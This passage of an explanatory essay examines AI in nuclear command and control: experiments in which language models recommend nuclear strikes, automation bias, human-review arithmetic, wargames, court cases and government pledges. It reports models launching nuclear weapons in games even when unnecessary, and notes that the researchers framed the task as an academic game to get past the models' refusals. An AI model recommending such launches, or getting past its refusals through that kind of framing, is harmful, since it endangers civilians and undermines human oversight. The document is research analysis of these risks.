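### Changing the language of the question

If the same question can produce different answers, small changes to the question might matter even more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested this by translating one scenario into Japanese, French and Portuguese. Two invented countries compete for a resource, and only the one the model advises has nuclear weapons. Nine rounds have already been played, so the model makes only the last decision. A nuclear launch destroys the opponent and wins the game, and the opponent cannot retaliate.

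The instructions contain nothing about civilians or morality. In one version the model's country is losing badly, in another the two countries are level, and in the third the model's country is already certain to win, so the launch is unnecessary. Touchent ran each combination of model, language and version 30 times.

When the launch was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93 percent of the English runs and 17 percent of the Japanese ones. When its country was losing, it launched in 97 percent of the English runs and 90 percent of the Japanese ones. Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese, but only when the launch was unnecessary. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched almost every time in every language.

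Touchent then separated the language of the instructions from the language in which Claude had to write its reasoning. Both versions below used the scenario in which Claude had already won.

| Language of the instructions | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Japanese | 80% launched | 7% launched |

The language of the reasoning mattered more. When the model reasoned in Japanese, it often mentioned moral cost or the loss of millions of lives, although the instructions mentioned neither. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, shaped by Hiroshima and Nagasaki, left associations in the training data that English writing did not. That is plausible but hard to verify without access to the data. Another Claude model translated the instructions, which is a possible flaw, but Gemini had no part in the translation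 and changed in the same direction.

The effect of telling Claude to reason in English is in some ways more worrying than the effect of Japanese. Claude launched in 40 percent of the English runs when it had no instruction about how to reason, and in 93 percent when a sentence told it to reason in English, which it would presumably have done anyway. A military contractor could add a sentence like that to a system without expecting it to change anything important.

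This game also shows that a scoring rule can count the right decision as an error. Launching is always the best move under the game's rules, because it guarantees victory without any penalty. A tester who scored the models by those rules would count a refusal to destroy a defenceless country as a mistake.

All three experiments tested GPT-5.2, and its results varied so much between them that no single number could describe how likely it is to recommend nuclear weapons.

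| Experiment | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Payne, games without a deadline | Reached the tactical level in 17% of games |
| Payne, games with a deadline | Reached the tactical level in 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues, escalation questions | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent, English instructions | Launched in 100% of runs |

Developers have since released newer models, which might do better or worse. Anyone considering one for military use would have to test that version with the instructions, documents and software it would have in service.

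### When people trust the machine too much

Governments that promise human control rely on people to reject bad advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied how well people do this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, and the researchers looked at when participants followed the advice.

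People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were more prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If the same is true of officers, a short introduction to an AI system could make them worse at checking it than no training, because it would give them confidence before they had learned where the system fails.

The participants were members of the public, and no one's life depended on their answers. Trained officers might be more careful, but they might also defer more to the system, because they would use it every day and see it answer correctly almost every time. The Patriot crews in 2003 had learned to trust their software in this way.

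### What a human check contributes

The value of a human check depends on how many of the machine's errors the reviewer catches. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 serious errors in 100,000 cases, and a person reviews every case. If the reviewer judges independently and catches 90 percent of the errors, 100 get through. If the reviewer defers to the machine and catches only 30 percent, 700 get through, even though a person has still reviewed every case.

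Now suppose engineers make the machine five times more reliable, and the reviewer responds by relaxing.

| Machine and reviewer | Machine errors | Share caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old machine, independent reviewer | 1,000 | 90% | 100 |
| New machine, deferring reviewer | 200 | 30% | 140 |
| New machine, independent reviewer | 200 | 90% | 20 |

The whole system is worse even though the new machine is much better, and someone who tested only the machine would report a large improvement in safety. With these catch rates, the machine would have to become more than seven times as reliable to make up for the reviewer's loss of independence.

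A second reviewer does not necessarily solve the problem. If two reviewers make unrelated mistakes and each catches 90 percent of errors, one error in 100 gets past both. If each catches only 30 percent, 49 in 100 do. In practice, the second reviewer might check even less carefully after seeing that the first had approved.

A reviewer has to accept correct advice as well as reject errors. Someone who rejected every alarm would reject all the false ones, but also all the real ones. A fair test would therefore mix correct and incorrect advice and count how often the reviewer rejects each. A state that can safely wait to see whether an alarm is real can accept a reviewer who is strongly inclined to doubt alarms.

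Reviewing a language model's recommendation is harder than reviewing an alarm, since there may be no agreed answer to compare it with. The reviewer can at least check whether the model contradicts itself. Suppose it recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five on average. A reviewer who asks once has a 20 percent chance of getting that recommendation, with no sign that it is unusual. Asking five times gives a 67 percent chance of seeing both kinds of answer. Asking in another language might reveal more. Neither method would expose a mistake that the model makes every time. Catching that kind of mistake requires a person or a source of information that does not depend on the model.

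### Players who gave up control of the launch

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) found in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* that some people remove the human check under pressure, whereas the previous examples assume that leaders want to keep it. In their wargame, 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed neighbour. The researchers randomly told some teams that the enemy could use a cyberattack to stop them from launching nuclear weapons, some that they could do the same to the enemy, some both, and some neither.

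Each team played two scenarios over about three hours. In the first, the neighbour took over a disputed region, and no team used nuclear weapons. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear strike, and 9 percent of teams used nuclear weapons.

Players whose weapons might not work tended to become more cautious, although the researchers had expected that fear of losing control might lead teams to strike early. No team used nuclear weapons unless it had its own cyberattack available. Among teams that had a cyberattack and no weakness of their own, 21 percent used nuclear weapons in the second scenario, but that is only about six teams, because the teams were divided among four groups. Schneider and colleagues still see a pattern in which confidence in a new technology was more dangerous than fear of one.

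Fear, by contrast, led many teams to give launch authority to lower-ranking commanders or try to automate the launch, to make sure they could still retaliate. One team planned to give orders for a "dead hand" like the Soviet system. Another told commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on the command system.

That last order would have made a false alarm much more likely to be fatal. A commander who has lost contact with the capital may be unable to tell an ordinary computer fault from an attack, so a chip failure like the one in June 1980 could then have met one of the conditions for nuclear retaliation. An automated launch system would also be vulnerable, because it would run on computers that the enemy might have hacked.

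Schneider told the journalist Ross Andersen, whose article Reader Supported News republished, that the players' wish to automate unsettled her more than anything else in the games. They rarely explained how their system would work or whether anyone could build it before the crisis ended. She called this "wishful thinking" by people who wanted to reduce uncertainty and did not understand how uncertain the algorithms were.

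Just over half of the full group of players were senior professionals, 18 percent were students or at the start of their careers, and 16 percent had nuclear expertise. This is a more mixed group than Andersen describes, which is one of former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers. The results are therefore better evidence of how educated people react to the problem than of what a particular president would do.

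### Are automated threats more believable?

Leaders might also automate a launch to frighten an opponent. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether this works in three survey experiments in Britain, two with members of the public and one with 117 Members of Parliament. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to respond with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, the warning was vague. In a second, Putin threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon and would make the final decision himself. In a third, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack.

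In the first public experiment, with 800 people, automation made the threat more believable. On average, participants put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when a computer controlled the launch than when Putin did. Twenty percent strongly opposed crossing his red line when the computer was in control, compared with 11 percent when he was.

Part of this effect may have come from a sentence stressing that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for a second experiment with about 1,060 people. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on people's willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

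The politicians reacted differently. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in both cases, so automation did not make the threat more credible to them. Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when a computer was in control. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were more cautious because they were less sure of their estimate for the automated system. Alternatively, they may have thought voters would accept a retreat more easily if Russia had done something so unprecedented.

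The public and the politicians also differed about the risk of an accident. In the first experiment, members of the public put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake about 13 percentage points higher with automation than without it. The politicians put it at 28 percent with automation and 26 percent without, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Both of the politicians' figures are very high, but they are opinions about an imaginary situation and don't measure how reliable either arrangement would be.

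An automated threat may therefore have some effect on an opponent, but the evidence that it works better than an explicit human threat is inconsistent among the people whose decisions matter most. Both kinds of explicit nuclear threat also worked against the state making them. Compared with a vague warning, they made the public more willing to increase military spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons.

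*Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games that CSIS, a Washington research institute, held in early 2023 for players with at least ten years of national security experience. The organisers randomly varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI, and found no observable effect on strategy. This is consistent with the British results, because a rival that uses AI throughout its military is less alarming than one that announces a machine with the power to launch. But it suggests that experienced people may not react strongly to AI unless someone connects it directly to a threat.

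### Can games and surveys stand in for real command?

The obvious objection to all of these experiments is that no lives were at stake. The models launched weapons only in a board game, and the people who automated retaliation were playing in a three-hour session. A real president would be responsible for millions of lives, might have only minutes to decide, and would have advisers who had trained for the situation.

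Schneider and colleagues reply that the alternatives are worse. Nuclear crises are rare and their records are often secret, so the available historical cases are few and may be unrepresentative. They argue that a long game with group discussion comes closer to real decision-making than a survey does, and they quote Thomas Schelling's observation that players could come to see a game as something that "could be real". War on the Rocks similarly argues that wargames can put people in complex situations for which little real-world data exists.

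Random assignment answers part of the objection. All of Schneider's teams played the same artificial game, so its artificiality cannot explain why only teams with a cyberattack available used nuclear weapons, although chance might with so few teams. Applying the percentages to real crises is much less safe. Nor can the 9 percent of human teams that used nuclear weapons be compared directly with the 95 percent of Payne's games, because Schneider's teams made a single plan in each scenario and had no opponent who responded, while Payne's models could provoke each other for up to 40 turns.

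Schwartz and Horowitz defend their use of ordinary citizens by citing an analysis of 162 pairs of experiments, in which elites and the public nearly always reacted in the same direction. They concede that the two groups differ more on nuclear questions, so they also surveyed politicians. That caution was justified, because the politicians and the public differed over credibility. Members of Parliament are a better sample for this purpose than the public, but they are not the small group who would advise a prime minister during an attack.

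Touchent presented the decision whether to launch a nuclear strike as a move in an academic game because several language models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly. The game format made the models easier to study, but it also removed a safeguard that might operate in real use. The launch rates therefore describe how the models behave once someone has found a way around their refusals. That is still relevant to a military system, because its designers would have good reason to prevent it from refusing to discuss nuclear weapons.

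The models may also be imitating the stories and strategy books they were trained on. Payne's two fictional states resembled the Cold War superpowers, and his scenarios described tests of resolve and the danger of appearing weak. He replies that some historical background is useful. He adds that the three models behaved very differently when given the same descriptions, so the background alone cannot explain their behavior. A model in a real crisis would also receive reports written in similar language, so if imitation is the cause, it could happen there too.

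Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and Jensen and colleagues say they do not support it. They also describe their multiple-choice questions as a simple version of the task, without the option to negotiate conditions or ask for more information. For a sample of questions, they let models reject every option, and the models did so in 19 percent of the escalation answers. Most of the alternatives combined the original options or added conditions to them, and only one included a nuclear element.

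Direct comparisons between people and models are rare. Jensen and colleagues cite a wargame without nuclear options, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which models could respond more aggressively than national security experts to the same US-China crisis. Jensen and colleagues call for expert answers to their own scenarios and for studies of people working with models. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* asks governments to fund more experimental wargames of this kind.

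The most useful experiment for missile warnings would have officers judge recorded false alarms and simulated attacks, some with a machine's advice and some without. The advice would sometimes be wrong. Researchers would know the right answer in each case, so they could count how many of the machine's errors the officers caught. Repeating the test under severe time pressure, after a long run of correct advice, would show whether the officers' catch rate stayed close to 90 percent or fell towards 30.

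## What courts and governments have decided

In 1984 Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, asked an American court to declare launch on warning unconstitutional, arguing that it left the decision to a computer. The courts never ruled on that argument. Since 2022, several nuclear-armed governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. These promises cover who makes the decision but set no limit on how often it may be wrong.

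### Johnson v. Weinberger

Johnson, a Londoner, went to court after the United States sent cruise missiles to Britain. With the support of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, he sued Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense. His complaint made the following argument:

1. The United States threatened to launch nuclear missiles, which nobody can recall, on an electronic warning and before anyone had confirmed an attack.
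2. The time to respond was too short for the president or his officers to exercise competent judgement.
3. The procedure was therefore essentially autonomous, and a computer error could well start a nuclear war.
4. That probability of error took away Congress's power to declare war and the president's power to command the armed forces.

Johnson argued that the time limit alone made the decision automatic, even with a president involved, so he did not have to show that anyone had connected a computer to the missiles.

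His lawyer, Claudia Brisson, argued the appeal before three judges of the Ninth Circuit in July 1985. She limited the claim to peacetime and to missiles aimed at another country, so it did not affect interceptors. She said Congress could remove one objection by approving launch on warning, but no vote could remove the objection that the president would be handing his discretion to a computer. This second objection went further than the written complaint, which relied on the probability of error, because it would apply however reliable the computer was.

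John Penrose, for the government, said the issue was whether a court should hear the case at all, not whether launch on warning was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that Black Americans could not be citizens. Under the political question doctrine, judges leave certain matters to Congress and the president. Penrose argued that the Constitution assigns military and diplomatic affairs to those two branches, and that judges had no workable standard for deciding such a case. He added that a missile fired from a submarine off Washington might land in three minutes, and that the Constitution could hardly forbid the government to prepare for that.

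The judges challenged both sides. When Penrose suggested that a nuclear launch would be a limited military action, at least in time, one judge replied that it would be "very limited in time for everyone". The judges also rejected Penrose's claim that Congress had approved the policy by funding it. They restated Johnson's theory more clearly than Brisson had, saying that if a system could start a war without a human decision, the decision to install it was in effect a declaration of war.

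But the bench also asked whether the Constitution would have required Congress to meet before American fighters could intercept the bombers heading for Pearl Harbor. It suggested that the ability to respond quickly might deter an attack. It also raised the objection from small risks, remarking that every machine is fallible, including the automobile.

The district judge dismissed Johnson's case in July 1984 because it raised "political issues" that courts are not competent to decide. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 1985 on different grounds, so it did not rule that the subject was outside judges' competence. It found no evidence that the United States had officially adopted launch on warning, and said that federal courts cannot give advisory opinions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985). Brisson had struggled at the hearing with the question of whether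 the policy existed. She first called launch on warning "openly threatened and certainly possible", then said that it already existed and that the complaint might need amending.

### The war plan the judges did not see

Launch on warning had been in the American war plan for six years by then. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that on 1 October 1979 planners added an option to launch land-based missiles under attack. They also show how long officials had argued about it.

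In 1968, planners at the Strategic Air Command called firing on warning "the best military answer" to one type of Soviet attack, but "politically unacceptable". Early in the Nixon administration, Lawrence Lynn, a White House analyst, prepared a case against firing on warning, based on error rates. He wrote that half of the initial reports from one kind of long-range radar were false. He also included the best evidence for firing on warning, a new satellite that might produce only one false alarm a year. A few years later, analysts at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas called the chance of a false alarm from any one system "negligible" and the chance of matching false alarms from two systems "infinitesimal". Like Marsh later, they assumed that false alarms in different systems were independent.

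By 1978 some Pentagon officials objected to retaliating within minutes for reasons that better sensors could not resolve. A study for President Carter's administration conceded that a president could decide that quickly but added that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". Its main argument for retaliating so quickly was that Soviet leaders would be less confident of a successful first strike if they thought the American missiles might already have been launched.

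In autumn 1979 William Odom, the officer who later woke Brzezinski during false alarms, recommended cancelling the new option. He wrote that the warning system was "just not good enough" to show that the missiles were under attack, and that many of the American warheads would hit empty Soviet silos. His memo probably went no further than Brzezinski. Within weeks, test data put a false Soviet attack on NORAD's screens. The Archive points out that this alarm also counts against Odom's argument, because the satellites he distrusted helped officers recognise that the attack was false.

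According to a 1981 report, the option might also be too slow. If Soviet submarines attacked American command centres, officials would have about 3.5 minutes from the first missile's appearance to assess the warning, decide and send the order. The report found no combination of systems and procedures fast enough. For that scenario, the Pentagon's own analysts had therefore reached a conclusion close to Johnson's second premise, that nobody would have time for competent judgement.

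President Reagan then ruled in National Security Decision Directive 13 that the United States would not "rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", though it had to be ready to send up its bombers, which it could recall. This roughly matches the argument from irreversibility, which separates actions that a false alarm could safely trigger from those that it could not. But the directive left launching missiles on warning as an option in the war plan. Its stated aim was to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about what the United States would do.

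Johnson lost because of the same uncertainty. An undeclared option to launch on warning was useful against Moscow because nobody outside the government could be sure of it, so he could not prove it was official policy. The judges may also have been right on the narrow point, since a directive not to rely on launch on warning is hard to describe as adopting it.

### Too early or too late to sue

Johnson tried again in May 1989, suing the chain of command for land-based missiles, down to the launch crews, over standing orders to launch at once on receiving a valid coded order. He alleged that a mistaken computer prompt could cause an accidental launch. As he reported in the RISKS Digest (1989), an online forum on the dangers of computers, government lawyers replied that an allegation of "high risk" only marginally affected how speculative his claim was and did not turn the risk into an injury.

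This way of treating risk suits ordinary disputes, in which someone can wait for the harm and then sue, but it works badly for a rare catastrophe. A system with a 1 percent chance each year of starting a nuclear war by mistake would have about a 40 percent chance of doing so within 50 years, yet in each of those years a plaintiff could complain only of a risk.

In *Greenham Women Against Cruise Missiles v. Reagan*, an appeals court held that the claims of members of Congress who had joined a challenge to cruise missiles were not yet ripe for decision.

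Waiting to sue until after the harm does not necessarily help, and after a full nuclear exchange there might be no court to hear the case. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan. Its owners sued, arguing that the attack was unjustified and that officials had falsely linked them to Osama bin Laden. In 2010 the full federal appeals court in Washington upheld the dismissal of the case as a political question, in an opinion by Judge Griffith.

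Judges are more willing to rule when a case depends on an ordinary statute. In 1988 the Ninth Circuit heard a challenge to radio towers built to carry launch orders during a nuclear war. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *No GWEN Alliance of Lane County v. Aldridge* (1988), the court held that local residents could sue and that the case was not a political question, because they were contesting the Air Force's environmental paperwork rather than its defence policy. But the residents lost on the most important issue, because the court did not require the Air Force to study the effects of nuclear war.

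The Supreme Court later seems to have strengthened this distinction in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton*, which held that when someone claims a right under a statute, a court should first interpret the statute, even if the subject is foreign policy. The Congressional Research Service's *The Political Question Doctrine* describes this as an apparent narrowing of the doctrine. A law that gave people an enforceable right against automated launch would therefore stand a better chance in court than Johnson's constitutional claim did. No such law exists, and even if one did, secrecy would make a violation hard to prove.

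### What governments have promised

Governments' commitments differ considerably in scope. In 2022 France, Britain and the United States promised to keep human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of messages from commanders and the requirement for "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision.

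| Commitment | A machine that launches | A machine that recommends or filters |
|---|---|---|
| France, Britain and the US, 2022 | Excluded | Human involvement required where the action is critical |
| US and China, 2024 | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Section 1638 | Excluded | Restricted only where it compromises safeguards |

The 2022 promise is the broadest of the three because it includes the word "informing." Software that selects which satellite data reach the president is plausibly critical to informing his decision, so a person would have to be involved at that stage too. But the three governments did not define "critical" or say how much involvement is enough, so an officer who glances at a processed display might satisfy the text.

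Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have not joined the 2022 or 2024 statements. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) call the Chinese commitment a valuable first step and overall progress among nuclear-armed states modest.

The newest agreement is also the least certain. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Bessent's version would be wider than the 2024 statement, because it covers all military decisions made with AI. It might also be weaker, because someone can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Without a text, nobody can tell what the two presidents meant.

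### Rules for other autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has written much more detailed rules for non-nuclear weapons. Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive permits weapons that select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, but most new ones need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attack are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it when there is an urgent military need.

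The directive also calls for realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, and for designs that reduce both the probability and the consequences of a mistaken attack. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original version in 2012, thinks these two quantities determine how much harm a weapon does by mistake. The directive leaves the person's role flexible, whereas the nuclear pledges require a person to be involved but don't require testing.

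A fixed rule about who decides is easier to justify for a nuclear launch, because nobody can rehearse a real one or stop it after a mistake. The software that informs the person deciding still needs testing, however, and the directive is the better model for that.

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic disagreed about who may set limits on the military's use of the company's AI model, Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

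Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, today's AI models were not reliable enough to run them. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. The courts did not have to decide whether he was right about reliability. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November 2026 that the majority on appeal had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

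The government's position has some merit, because a supplier that can alter or restrict a weapon's software during a war has power nobody elected it to hold. But if suppliers cannot impose limits, the main restrictions left on autonomous weapons are ones the Pentagon can rewrite or waive. As with launch on warning, judges ruled on related legal questions and left the military to decide how much error is acceptable.

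### The analysis before the order

Critics of the nuclear pledges most often say that they protect the last step and neglect the earlier ones. Isabelle Williams writes in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) that AI already supports intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, so it could shape how leaders interpret a warning and what they think an enemy intends. She doubts that human control means much when leaders depend on AI assessments, or when AI has sped up events so much that they have to rely on it.

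Some of this software is close to the warning system itself. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a program that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The program uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is likely to be a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has also announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other data to find connections that human analysts might miss.

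A president could keep full control of the launch decision while such programs determined most of what he knew. A software error might then cause a launch even though every official had complied with the 2024 statement. People also made every decision about the Chinese ship, yet they nearly boarded it because of a chatbot's false report.

Banning AI from this work would be a mistake, though. Suppose an alarm has a 1 percent chance of being real, as in the earlier Bayes example. If software removed nine out of ten false alarms without missing any attacks, a remaining alarm would have about a 9 percent chance of being real. Agahi adds that AI could spot a faulty sensor from unusual readings, which would have helped in several past false alarms. A good rule would have to allow these uses while preventing the software from becoming the only source of information, for example by letting officers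 see the original sensor data.

The American military can keep its pledge to leave a human "in the loop" while automating much of the work that humans did. In 1989 the Air Force planned to automate the processing of launch orders in its missile control centres. Crews had been checking each message by hand against secret code books, and a computer would now sort and check the messages. In an article reproduced in the RISKS Digest, an Air Force official promised that "Man will remain in the loop". Blair told the same reporter that the change would reduce human judgement at the control centres, but that this mattered little because most of the judgement took place higher up. He was probably right about that one upgrade, but a series of such changes, at every level from the sensors to the silos, could leave the president, who would have the least time, as the only effective human check.

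### Promises that nobody can check

The pledges also cannot be verified. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show whether the software in a command bunker waits for human approval. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), calls the principle of a human in the loop "necessary" but "insufficient", and says governments have not agreed on definitions or on a way to hold one another to account. Nuclear-armed states have not held sustained talks on how each would apply the principle.

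This matters less than it would in a treaty that limits weapons, where a state that secretly builds extra missiles may gain an advantage over a rival that keeps its word. Secretly giving a machine authority to launch mainly increases a state's own risk of starting a war by accident. It also adds little deterrence, because a threat cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it. So most governments have a reason to keep this promise even if nobody is monitoring them.

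That reasoning is weaker for software that filters or recommends. A government may sincerely believe that such software adds speed and accuracy while its officers still make the decisions. It could break the spirit of the 2022 promise without noticing, and foreign inspectors would find this even harder to detect than its own staff would. The reasoning also fails for a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for that reason and did not publicize it.

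### Is AI anywhere near launch authority?

Some analysts think the pledges address a danger that hardly exists. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a launch, now or in the future. There are no data from nuclear wars to train it on, and an enemy could try to deceive it. More importantly, political leaders want to make such a momentous decision themselves. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission may order a launch. On this view, Biden and Xi agreed so easily because neither had ever considered letting a machine decide.

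The commentary also cites a study of more than 9,000 requests for AI-related projects from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is decent evidence about China's general priorities but weaker evidence about nuclear command, because a government is unlikely to publish its most secret projects. Scharre and Depp write that, for now, AI for nuclear operations is also "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some work continues, such as using AI to protect nuclear communications from hackers.

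These writers are probably right that no government is about to let a machine order a nuclear launch. The prediction that none ever will is less certain, given Perimeter and the teams in Schneider's wargame that tried to automate retaliation. A leader who wants to keep control may still prefer automated retaliation to no retaliation.

The commentary's account of the more realistic dangers mostly supports critics of the pledges. According to the commentary, AI is likely to mislead leaders through false images, flawed analysis and overconfidence. AI also helps new gliding missiles manoeuvre around sensors, it warns, so defenders detect them late and may have fewer than ten minutes to respond. The commentary's proposed remedy is to regulate these missiles and educate leaders about AI instead of pursuing "purely symbolic measures". But a government can do these things and still make a pledge,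 which requires little effort and would make a later decision to automate more embarrassing.

### Fail-safe reviews

Williams proposes that every nuclear-armed state carry out fail-safe reviews. These comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of nuclear weapons and related systems aim to minimise the risk of accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States held one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for 2022. Because a review covers all these systems, it can include software that no pledge mentions. States also don't need to trust their rivals, because each examines its own systems for its own benefit.

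AI would make such reviews harder. Williams explains that earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behave as their designers intended, that people make the important judgements, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. All three assumptions may fail for AI. Developers of advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials do not understand the models. Commercial firms also update their models often, so a review could be out of date within months.

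A review might answer questions that a pledge leaves open. Reviewers could trace each item on a president's screen back to its source and list every program that had altered or ranked it. They could feed false data into the system during an exercise and count how often officers caught the error. They could also try to estimate the total risk, though this would be difficult, and compare it with a numerical limit of the kind Saltini and Pan propose. The results would stay secret in most countries, so the public would have to trust that officials had acted on them.

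Kimball suggests automated "firebreaks", which would block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A firebreak could fail by blocking something a state needed to do, such as moving its missiles out of danger. He also wants the major nuclear powers to formally commit to human control and to move away from plans for prompt retaliation.

Neither a pledge nor a review gives a president more time. Blair wanted to remove launch on warning from the president's options and build a command system that could survive an attack and then retaliate. American leaders have come close to agreeing with him. As a candidate, George W. Bush said that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create "unacceptable risks", and President Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack. According to the National Security Archive, neither changed the policy, perhaps because they wanted to avoid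 a conflict with the Pentagon.
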